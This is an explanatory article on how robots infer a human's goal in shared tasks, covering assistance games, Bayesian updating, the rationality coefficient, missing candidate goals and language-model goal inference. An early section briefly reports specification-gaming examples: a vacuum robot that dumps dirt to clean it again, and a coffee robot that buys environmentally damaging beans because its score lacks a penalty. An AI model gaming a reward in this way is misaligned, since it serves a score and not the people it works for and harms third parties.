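# How a robot infers a human's goal from the states of a shared task

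## The shared task and what each partner knows

Goal inference in human–robot collaboration is the problem of working out what a person wants from a task they share with a robot. In a simple case, a human and a robot arm hold two sides of a board with a ball on it, and either can tilt the board. The human wants the ball to come to rest at some spot on the board, but the robot isn't told where. It must use a camera image of the ball to work out which way to tilt its own side. *Forming Real-World Human-Robot Cooperation for Tasks with General Goal* (Tao, Bowman and colleagues, 2020) describes this task and a trial of it with 15 people.

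The same problem comes up wherever people and robots handle things together. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) review the field in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*. They describe handovers, where the robot has to estimate which object the person wants or where the exchange will take place, and joint carrying, where it may have to infer where the object should end up. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot through imperfect controls and the robot supplies the precision. The reviewers also warn that researchers use "intention" and "goal" for very different things, including strategies, object choices and preferences, so it helps to define the terms first.

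A *state* is a description of the shared task at one moment. Tao and colleagues use two numbers, the ball's coordinates (x, y) on the board. These leave out velocity, so the state is the same whether the ball is resting at a spot or rolling through it, even though its next position will differ. A *state trajectory* is the sequence of states over time, such as (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1). It doesn't record who caused each change, so a drift to the right may be the human's work, the robot's, or both.

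A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Part of a policy might be "when the ball is left of centre, tilt right." A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the robot tries to maximise the total score. If the designer knew the resting place, the score at each step could be the negative of the ball's distance from it.

The *goal* is the outcome the human wants. A goal that is one exact position or object, such as a point with two coordinates, is a *target*. Tao and colleagues add the *general goal*, a rough area or direction that the human has not yet narrowed down, such as "somewhere in the lower left, well away from the edge."

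A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of planning, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a reward function. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) separates the environment in this model from the goal because a robot can't learn both in the same way. With enough data, a robot can learn how the environment behaves, such as how a ball rolls, but it can't learn what the human wants from any amount of data unless it also assumes some link between what people want and what they do.

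### Why the robot has to infer the goal

On the board, the designer cannot write the reward function in advance because the resting place differs from one person to the next, and the designer is not there when the person picks it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) makes the more general point that as robots move into more varied settings, prespecified routines will not be enough, and robots will have to adapt to their users' needs on the spot. Inference also changes the designer's job. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the developer supplies a model of the task and of the person, or a way to learn these from experience, instead of hand-coding a helpful response for every foreseen situation.

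A second reason is that people leave things out when they write objectives down, even when the goal seems obvious to them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the owner of a coffee robot writes a score for ranking drinks. To free up money for brewing equipment, the robot buys black-market beans from growers who damage the environment, because the score includes no penalty for doing so.

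Inference does not remove this difficulty entirely. In another version of the coffee example, the robot learns from the owner's daily orders. The owner usually picks rich drinks but sometimes picks a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no variable for the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes and stops making light drinks. The designer does not have to write the goal, but still has to decide which variables a goal could depend on.

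Fern and colleagues show that if the robot knows the human's goal, its problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, with the human's likely responses included in the rule for how states change. If the goal is hidden, the robot faces a collection of MDPs, one for each possible goal, without knowing which of them it is in. Suppose the ball might belong in any of nine places. Each of the nine planning problems may be easy, but the same ball positions occur in all of them, so the current state alone doesn't give the robot enough information to act on. The robot learns almost nothing from seeing the ball at the centre, but it learns a good deal if the human has twice pulled the ball back from the right-hand edge. Its policy therefore has to draw on the history.

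Fern and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-complete even when actions have perfectly predictable effects, so no fast general method is known. They acknowledge that the proof relies on unusual cases, in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. When people tilt a board, their actions reveal more about their goal.

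The gap also appears in less contrived tasks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help build houses in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but was little help without it. A simulated human working alone finished about 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the PPO assistant, the human needed 203 to finish about 72%, and the assistant's own share of the finished house was zero. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly at first, is penalised, and learns to do almost nothing. PPO could learn to build, but not when it also had to work out what to build. A method that learned to predict the human separately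 from choosing actions reduced the human's placements and removals to 158.

### The assistance game

The usual formal model of this situation is the *assistance game*, a two-player game with one shared reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as having the following parts, illustrated here with the board.

- A set of states $S$: the possible positions of the ball.
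- Two action sets, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot: the tilts that each can apply. They need not be the same.
- A transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$: the probability of each next position, given the present one and both tilts.
- A set of goal parameters $\Theta$. Each value $\theta$ picks out one possible goal, for instance the coordinates of one resting place.
- A shared reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which scores a state and a pair of actions for a given $\theta$.
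- A prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$: the probability of each starting state and goal before play begins. Both players know it.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both players see the state and choose an action, both earn the same reward, and each sees what the other did; the transition rule then produces the next state. The robot's policy can use the whole record of states and actions. It cannot use the rewards, which would leak the goal: a score that rose whenever the ball neared the target would soon lead the robot there without any attention to the human. A pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the human and $\pi^R$ for the robot, is as good as the total reward it can expect,

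$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where the average runs over the goals and starting states in the prior and over whatever chance there is in the actions and the ball's movement.

No term in this sum rewards the robot for learning or the human for teaching. The robot still has a reason to learn, and the human to teach, because the ball reaches its place sooner if the robot finds out where that place is.

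Because the robot shares the human's reward, it should use an inferred goal to help the human rather than adopt the goal for itself. In the assistance game, the robot's objective is the human's reward throughout, and only its information about that reward changes. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, recovers a reward function from behaviour that it assumes is optimal or nearly so. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the recovered reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a robot that has watched someone's morning routine should make the coffee the next day while the person is still washing.

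Fern and colleagues presented a first version of the idea in 2007, before it had a name. In their version, an assistant watches a person and treats the person's goal as a hidden part of the state. Their 2014 paper calls such problems hidden-goal MDPs. The goals come from a finite list, such as the dishes someone might cook or the folders someone might want to open, and the person and the assistant take turns. The person acts by a fixed policy that depends on the current state and the goal and "need not be optimal in any sense".

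Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) called their model *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* and count the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of it. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, like the ball and the board, whereas the later model makes the human a player who can choose an action partly for what it will reveal to the robot. Laidlaw and colleagues, like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, use "assistance game" as a newer name for the same model. Hadfield-Menell is stricter about the terms, and told Filan that the 2016 model is only the "simplest base case" of a wider class.

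The order of moves varies from paper to paper. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human go first, so the robot sees each human action before it responds. On the board, both partners tilt at the same time. The robot's observations are a harder mismatch, because in the standard game the robot sees every human action, while a camera pointed at the ball records only a state trajectory.

### Three kinds of ignorance

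The standard assistance game is designed to model the robot's ignorance of the goal. The robot starts with a set of possible goals and a probability for each, and it knows how the ball responds to a tilt. If the true goal is missing from the set, as the calorie budget was, nothing the human does can add it. Filan said in the interview that an inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but it can't really recover when the true hypothesis was never included.

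The human may also not know the exact target. The standard game rules this out, since $\theta$ is fixed before play and the human sees it at once. Hadfield-Menell conceded to Filan that complete knowledge of an unchanging objective "seems perhaps fishy", and he has worked on versions without it. In an early one, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), neither player knows the reward function, and only the human sees the rewards as they arrive. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar case, using the example of a person trying different ways to arrange a desk. In each round the human asks for one of several options, the robot decides which option to carry out, and only the human sees how good it was. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can do lasting damage here by assuming that the person already knows best. If the human always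 asks for whatever has looked best so far, and the robot always carries out the most frequent request, then in some such problems there is a real chance that the pair will settle permanently on an inferior option.

Even these models give the human a fixed answer to discover, which a more general goal may not have. The participants in Tao and colleagues' study knew roughly which area felt comfortable but not which exact position was safe, because they did not know how the ball would behave. The place where a pair settles can also depend on how the robot acts along the way, so it is hard to say what $\theta$ would have been at the start of such a run. A changing preference is a separate case. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows $\theta$ to differ from round to round, but it is still the human's private information each time.

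Finally, the human may not know the robot's policy. The definition of the game doesn't require this knowledge, but the standard solution assumes it. That solution is the pair of policies with the highest $J$, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$.

One of their examples shows how much the human's choice can depend on this. A person wants paperclips and staples; a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Giving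 up 0.02 at first gains 4.1 later, but only someone who can predict the robot's response to both choices can see this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both partners to follow an agreed policy is infeasible in practice. Fern and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a fixed human policy, since a person who acts only on the state and the goal doesn't need to model the robot. But Hoffman and colleagues note that real people adapt to whatever the robot does, so what it has inferred about them soon goes out of date.

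Tao and colleagues did not tell participants an initial goal position or the robot's policy, and none of the participants had used the set-up before. The human and the robot therefore each had something to learn about the other, and the human still had to choose a target.

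## Updating a belief over candidate goals

If the robot can see every action the human takes, for instance through a sensor that records each tilt on the human's side of the board, it keeps a probability for each candidate goal and revises the probabilities after every action. With only a camera on the ball, it would first have to work out which movements the human caused. Hoffman and colleagues count this kind of updating among the main approaches to inferring goals in human–robot collaboration. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) still uses it in a system that decides how much help to give a person steering a cursor or a robot arm.

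### Bayes' rule, one tilt at a time

The *prior* is the robot's probability for each goal before an observation, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. "Belief" here means the current posterior. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed action if a given goal were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\, b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')\, b_t(g')}$$

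The robot multiplies its probability for each goal by the likelihood of the action under that goal. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so the new probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are the prior for the next action.

Suppose a board has three targets: A in the top right corner, B in the bottom right corner and C on the left edge. The robot starts by giving each target an equal probability of being the human's goal. The human tilts the board so that the ball rolls up, then to the right.

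| Target | Prior | Likelihood of "up" | Belief | Likelihood of "right" | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top right | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| B, bottom right | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| C, left edge | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The likelihoods in a column don't have to add up to 1, because each one assumes a different goal. For any one goal, the probabilities of all the tilts the human could have made add up to 1.

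After the tilt to the right, the products are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the last column. A's probability rises a little, but only because C loses most of its probability. A remains 3.5 times as probable as B, since people heading for either right-hand corner would tilt right equally often. To tell A from B, the robot needs to see an action that people take more often for one than for the other, such as a tilt up or down once the ball is near the right edge.

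The rule also treats each action as independent evidence. If a person misjudges the slope and tilts the same wrong way five times, the robot counts that one mistake as five pieces of evidence. Hoffman and colleagues note that Bayesian methods need little computation and are easy to interpret because the probabilities are explicit, but that the results depend heavily on the prior and on the researcher's modelling choices. The most important of these choices is usually the likelihood.

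### Where the likelihoods come from

The usual choice is the *noisily rational model*, in which the human takes better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';g)}}$$

$Q(s,a;g)$ is the total reward the human can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for goal $g$. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a person walking across a room, where $Q$ is the negative sum of the next step's length and the remaining distance to the destination. As a shortcut, Farhadi and colleagues score each joystick input by how far it departs from the best one, weighting direction by 0.7 and size by 0.3.

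The number $\beta$, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the human favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the model assigns less probability to mistakes.

Suppose the ball is midway between two targets, one fifty steps to the left and the other fifty steps to the right, and each tilt moves it one step. If the human wants the right-hand target, a tilt to the left wastes two steps, one out and one back, so the values of $Q$ for the two tilts differ by 2. A tilt to the right therefore multiplies the odds that the human wants the right-hand target by $e^{2\beta}$.

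| $\beta$ | Chance of the correct tilt | Odds after one tilt | Tilts in a row to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 1.1 to 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 485 million to 1 | 1 |

Suppose the real person slips about once in ten tilts, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.1. A robot that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.05 will infer the target slowly, and may still be unsure when the ball is more than halfway there. A robot that assumes 10 will be certain of a target after one tilt, and it will be the wrong target if that tilt was a slip. These values of $\beta$ also depend on the units of $Q$. If the designer measures distance in half-steps, every $Q$ doubles, and $\beta$ has to halve to describe the same person.

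Setting $\beta$ too high does more harm than setting it too low, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). They prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. In the example, a wrong tilt has a probability of at most $e^{-2\beta}$ under the true target, or about two in a billion at $\beta = 10$. The robot therefore nearly rules out the true target after a wrong tilt.

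Ghosal and colleagues also tested measuring $\beta$ first as a remedy. In simulated grid worlds, they gave the simulated human four known reward functions, collected five responses to each and fitted $\beta$ to them. The robot then inferred an unknown reward function from five more responses. When the human was very noisy, the fitted value gave much better inferences than the common default of 1, and did about as well as the true value. On the board, this would mean asking the person to bring the ball to a few marked spots before the real task. If that isn't possible, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing a low value for $\beta$.

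### Inferring $\beta$ together with the goal

The robot can also treat $\beta$ as a second unknown and keep a probability for every pair of a goal and a $\beta$. Fisac and colleagues give the update, which is Bayes' rule again:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta, g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta, g)\, b_t(\beta, g)$$

If the human in the two-target example tilts right, right, left, right, a robot with $\beta$ fixed at 10 ends up with odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 on the right-hand target. If the robot instead starts with equal probabilities on both targets and on the three values of $\beta$ in the table, the single left tilt nearly rules out $\beta = 10$. The robot then gives the right-hand target a probability of 72%, which is more sensible when one of the four tilts was in the other direction.

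Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ mainly as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person, rather than as a fact about the person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation with a small drone flying through the same space. One drone assumed $\beta = 0.05$, another assumed $\beta = 10$, and a third inferred $\beta$ from about ten possible values. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the drone that inferred $\beta$ generally kept further away from them and reached its own destination sooner. Because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the drone as a partner in a shared task would.

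Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't change the form of the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained house-building assistants with eight models of the human. The assistants trained with rational or noisily rational models did worst, and those trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players did best.

### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. Suppose the human is heading for a place that isn't on the list, and at each step the observed tilt has a likelihood of 0.02 under target A and 0.01 under target B. Both targets explain the tilts badly, but each tilt is twice as likely under A, so after ten steps the robot gives A a probability of 99.9%. Dividing by the total hides how badly both targets explained the tilts.

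In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) moved a simulated robot arm along the best path to a goal the robot did not know. The robot's belief in one of the goals it did know quickly rose to 1. A system that set its level of help by that belief would have taken all control away from the user.

Their solution is to estimate a separate $\beta$ for each known goal:

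$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + w_g)}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions in each action, and $\lambda$ is a constant that comes from the prior on $\beta$. The term $w_g$ is the effort the person has wasted if $g$ is the goal. It equals the effort spent so far plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed to reach $g$ from the start. If one goal has a high $\hat\beta_g$, the robot helps with that goal. If every goal has a low one, the robot treats its list of goals as incomplete and hands back control.

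Eleven people tried this method in a simulator. On tasks missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard method that assumed $\beta = 1$. They did about as well as with no help, which is the most one can expect from a robot that doesn't know the task. Each person then demonstrated the missing tasks five times, and once the robot had added them to its list, its help reduced their effort. Zurek and colleagues concede that a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal could look like someone doing something new.

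*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses $\beta$ in the same way, and suggests that a robot moving an object with a person could stop and ask when its confidence is low. The person's goal can be missing from the candidates simply because of a camera's view of a table. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), which reports a study with 18 users, one of the systems listed only objects in a single plane, so it never considered the object the person was reaching for.

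### Plans that fail

The noisily rational model assumes that a person knows the value of every action and occasionally picks a worse one by mistake. But people also go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead, and then they backtrack or get stuck. The model also requires a lot of computation, because the robot needs $Q$ for every candidate goal and so has to solve every planning problem in advance.

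An early alternative came from Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, who moved the mistakes from the actions to the planning. Their simulated person draws a random search budget, which limits how many states the person will explore before acting. The person searches for a route within that budget, usually but not always looking at the most promising states first, and follows the partial plan that results. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, the person plans again. The likelihood of a series of actions is now a sum over all the plans $p$ that could have produced it:

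$$P(a_{1:t} \mid s_{1:t}, g) = \sum_{p_{1:t}} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\, P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)$$

There are far too many possible plans to sum over, so the algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a limited number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a guess only when its plan runs out, gives more weight to guesses that match the observations, and can drop those that don't. The algorithm observes states rather than actions, but when a single agent moves through a predictable world, each action can be inferred from the change of state.

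One test world was a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one run, the agent used its first key on a door near the blue gem without realizing that it needed to collect two more keys first. It could no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still identified blue as the goal. In another run, the agent picked up one key and then went back for a second, and the algorithm changed its inferred goal from the yellow gem to the blue one. A comparison method that assumes a noisily rational agent stayed with yellow, because it assigns considerable probability to agents undoing their own moves at random.

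Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such runs, six of which included detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those of the comparison method, even though the comparison method was given the routes in advance to help compute its values. Without the routes, its computation never converged in the maze. Its top guess three quarters of the way through a run was right 33% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 74% for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The latter also took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 for the comparison method.

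The noisily rational method did better in the smallest world, a taxi problem with 125 states, scoring 92% against 67% at the same point. Tan and colleagues generated the imperfect runs with the same planning model that their algorithm assumes, which favours the algorithm. The fairer test used routes from five people, and the algorithm's top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task. All the tests used a fixed list of at most 20 goals.

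### Fixed lists and proposed candidates

A designer can list the candidate goals when there are three gems or nine spots on a board, but can't list everything someone might do in a kitchen. Language models contain a good deal of information about such activities, so researchers have tried using them to infer goals.

Large language models are not always good at updating. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, giving each a list of possible goals and between 10% and 100% of an agent's actions. GPT-4o included the true goal among its top choices 44% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them, so its answers in effect reflected only its prior. Over the same range, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, rose from 47% to 79%, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 67% to 97%. GPT-OSS-20B started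 high partly because, with little evidence, it named about five goals as tied for first place. A conventional method, which counts how many of the unavoidable steps towards each goal have already happened, rose from 45% to 99%.

Another option is to have the language model propose goals and use Bayes' rule to weigh them. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the candidates are short computer programs that describe a task, and the likelihood comes from a planner with limited rationality. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. The system describes the scene to a language model and repeatedly asks what the person might want to do. It groups answers that mean the same thing and stops asking when no more than 5% of the answers so far have come up only once, a sign that it has found most of the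 likely goals. The number of times each goal came up determines its prior. Each joystick input then updates the belief, with a likelihood that depends on how closely the input aligns with the motion a goal would require.

The system caps each goal's probability at 0.95 so that new input can still change the robot's estimate. If the person's input points away from what every candidate would require, the robot selects none of them. The language model keeps proposing new goals, using the record of those already completed or rejected. In a study with 12 people, the system had about the same success rate and completion time as unaided control, but people spent less time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives. The system is most likely to miss unusual goals because it discards any that came up only once.

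### Combining actions with language

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, also use what the person says to infer the goal. In their cooking task, the human and the robot take turns, and the human begins with a vague request such as "I want a savory dinner meal". A language model keeps a ranked list of dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, adding and dropping dishes as the task proceeds. It also estimates each dish's probability directly, rather than deriving it from an explicit model of how people act. When the robot is uncertain enough to justify interrupting, it asks the question whose answer is expected to narrow the list most.

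Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations with 30 recipes that averaged about 23 steps. In the open version, the robot did not know the recipes.

| Method, open version | Steps with the right top guess | Mistaken actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 57% | 13.4 |
| Actions and language, no questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Actions and language, with questions (small model) | 75% | 4.1 |
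| Actions and language, with questions (large model) | 79% | 3.1 |

Combining the two sources hardly improved the top guess over dialogue alone, but it cut mistakes by more than half. This may be because the right dish was almost always among the top three guesses (98% of steps), and many actions, such as boiling water, suit several dishes. Asking questions, about two per run, did improve the top guess. Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through a run, which is hard to reconcile with a top guess that was wrong in at least a fifth of all steps.

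In the closed version, the robot had the list of 30 recipes, but the list alone did not help much. With questions, the robot's top guess was right in 64% of steps. When the robot also had a large bank of ways to cook each dish and a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, the figure rose to 95% and the mistakes disappeared. Knowing how people pursue each goal therefore helped more than having the list of goals.

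The simulated cooks made no errors and never changed their minds. The only real-world test was three trials with members of the research group, in which the robot computed for 12 to 14 seconds at each step. A robot can also gather evidence without asking, by steering the task towards situations where people with different goals would act differently, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026).

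### Training a model to infer goals

Proposing and weighing candidates at every step is slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead train a small language model to produce several hypotheses about a person's goal, with probabilities, in one go. Nobody has to label the true goals in the training data. For hypotheses $m_1, \dots, m_N$ with stated probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the model earns the reward

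$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\, P(m_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is high when the hypotheses make the person's actions likely and are plausible to begin with. The second part, the entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability out. For any set of hypotheses, $R$ is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, which is Bayes' rule. With the three targets and two tilts from the first example, the best probabilities would again be 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. Without the entropy term, all the probability would go to A.

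Zhang and colleagues tested the models as helpers in a simulated household, where the helper had to work out which objects a person was collecting and where they should go. They measured how much faster the person finished with help than alone. Training raised the speedup of the small model Qwen3-4B from 2.3% to 19.1%, compared with 17.7% for the much larger Gemini-3-Flash. Qwen's speedup was only 5.2% when it was trained without the entropy term, 10.3% when it was allowed one hypothesis at a time, and 17.0% without the prior. The prior also keeps the model from naming every object in the house as part of the goal, which would make any action look likely. Training helped another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, much less, raising its speedup from 2.3% to 4.3%.

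In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up.

Twelve people then played the human in four of the household tasks. The trained model sped them up by 19.7%, Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%, and the untrained model by 2.6%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant with so few people. The method doesn't need labelled goals, but it does need a likelihood, which is how probable the person's actions are given each goal. A planner provided this in the grid world, and another language model estimated it in the household tasks. If those estimates are wrong about how people behave, the trained model will learn the same error.

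## Telling the human's influence from the robot's own

The methods so far compare candidate goals by how well they explain the human's actions, so the robot needs a record of those actions. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the joystick commands are that record. In Fu and colleagues' system, the arm follows a blend of the human's command and the robot's own, but the robot receives the human's command separately before blending them. A camera over a board that both partners tilt can't record the human's actions separately, because both partners' tilts move the ball at once.

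### The likelihood of a movement

The noisily rational model gives the probability of the human's action in a state, but not the probability of the next state. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, make this point about an earlier method for inferring subgoals, whose formula models actions given the states and doesn't explain where the states come from. To score a movement of the ball, the robot has to add the assistance game's transition rule $T$:

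$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, g) = \sum_{a^H} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \pi(a^H \mid s, g)$$

For each action $a^H$ the human could have taken, the robot multiplies the probability that a person with goal $g$ would take that action by the probability that the action would have moved the ball from $s$ to $s'$, given the robot's own action $a^R$. The sum of these products is the likelihood of the movement, which replaces the likelihood of the action in Bayes' rule. The robot sums over the human's possible actions because it didn't observe which one the human took. Its own action is known, so it stays fixed.

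Suppose the ball sits on a rail and the possible goals are the two ends. The ball moves by the sum of the two pushes, where positive means right. The human always pushes with a strength of 0.5, towards the goal with probability 0.8. The robot believes with probability 0.6 that the goal is the right-hand end, so it pushes +1. The human wants the left-hand end and pushes −0.5, so the ball moves half a unit to the right.

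Only a human push of −0.5 could have produced this movement, since a push of +0.5 would have moved the ball by 1.5. The sum therefore has one term that isn't zero. It equals 0.2 if the goal is on the right and 0.8 if it is on the left, and the belief in right becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.27$$

A robot that ignores its own push concludes from the same movement that the human pushed right. It uses 0.8 where it should use 0.2, and its belief in right rises to 0.86. The table shows what happens if both partners then repeat their pushes.

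| How the robot interprets the movement | Belief in right at first | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own push | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Allows for its push, but sees only the ball's direction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Subtracts its push from the distance the ball moved | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The middle row describes a robot with a poor camera. The robot's push was stronger than the human's, so the ball would have rolled right whatever the human did. Its direction therefore contains no information about the human's goal, and all the evidence is in how far it rolled.

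### How the robot confirms its own guess

The robot that ignores its own push treats movement it caused as evidence of the human's goal. It pushes right because it believes right is the more likely goal, the ball rolls right because the robot's push is stronger than the human's, and the movement then raises the robot's belief in right. After five steps that belief is above 0.999, although the human has pushed left every time. If the belief in right had started at 0.4, the robot would have pushed left and become just as sure of left.

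Watching for longer doesn't help, because the final belief depends only on which way the robot leaned at the start. Assuming a more reliable human makes the problem worse. If the robot thinks people push towards their goal 95% of the time, each step multiplies the odds by 19 instead of 4. The human can stop this only by pushing harder than the robot.

### Recognising goals from states or from actions

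With only one agent, a record of states can be more useful than a record of actions. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) compared the two kinds of record on a block-stacking puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid, with four similar candidate goals in each problem. Their program learned a table of $Q$ values for each goal, then scored an observed run against each table and chose the goal with the highest total.

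Given both states and actions, the program added up $Q_g(s_i, a_i)$ over the run. Given only states, the program assumed the agent took the best action each time, so it added up $\max_a Q_g(s_i, a)$. Given only actions, it had to guess the states, so for each action it picked the most valuable state in which that action would have been best.

All three versions did well on the two puzzles, but the version with actions alone failed on the grid. Only 23% of the goals it named were right, about the same as guessing among four, compared with 70% for the version that had both. Any given move is the best one in about half of the grid's squares, so a list such as "up, right, right" is of little use without the agent's starting position.

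On a shared board, however, the score based on states alone would repeat the error of the robot that ignores its own push, because the score adds up the value of every state the ball passes through, no matter who moved it there. A robot that rolled the ball towards the right-hand target would raise that target's score.

### What the correction needs

The robot needs the transition rule $T$ to subtract its own influence. It can learn part of this rule beforehand by moving the ball by itself, but the board may respond differently when a person holds the other side.

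The robot also needs a record of its own actions that matches the camera images in time. Suppose it has just switched from pushing −1 to pushing +1, and its record is one step late. The ball moves by +0.5, the robot subtracts its earlier push of −1, and it concludes that the human pushed +1.5 to the right when the human pushed left.

Noise weakens the evidence. Suppose random bumps add a normally distributed error to each movement. After a movement of +0.5, the robot can no longer rule out that the human pushed right and a bump held the ball back, so both terms contribute to the sum.

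| Standard deviation of the bumps | Belief in right after the movement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.53 |

As the noise grows, the belief stays closer to the original 0.60. If the robot knows how large the noise is, it can make up for this by observing more movements.

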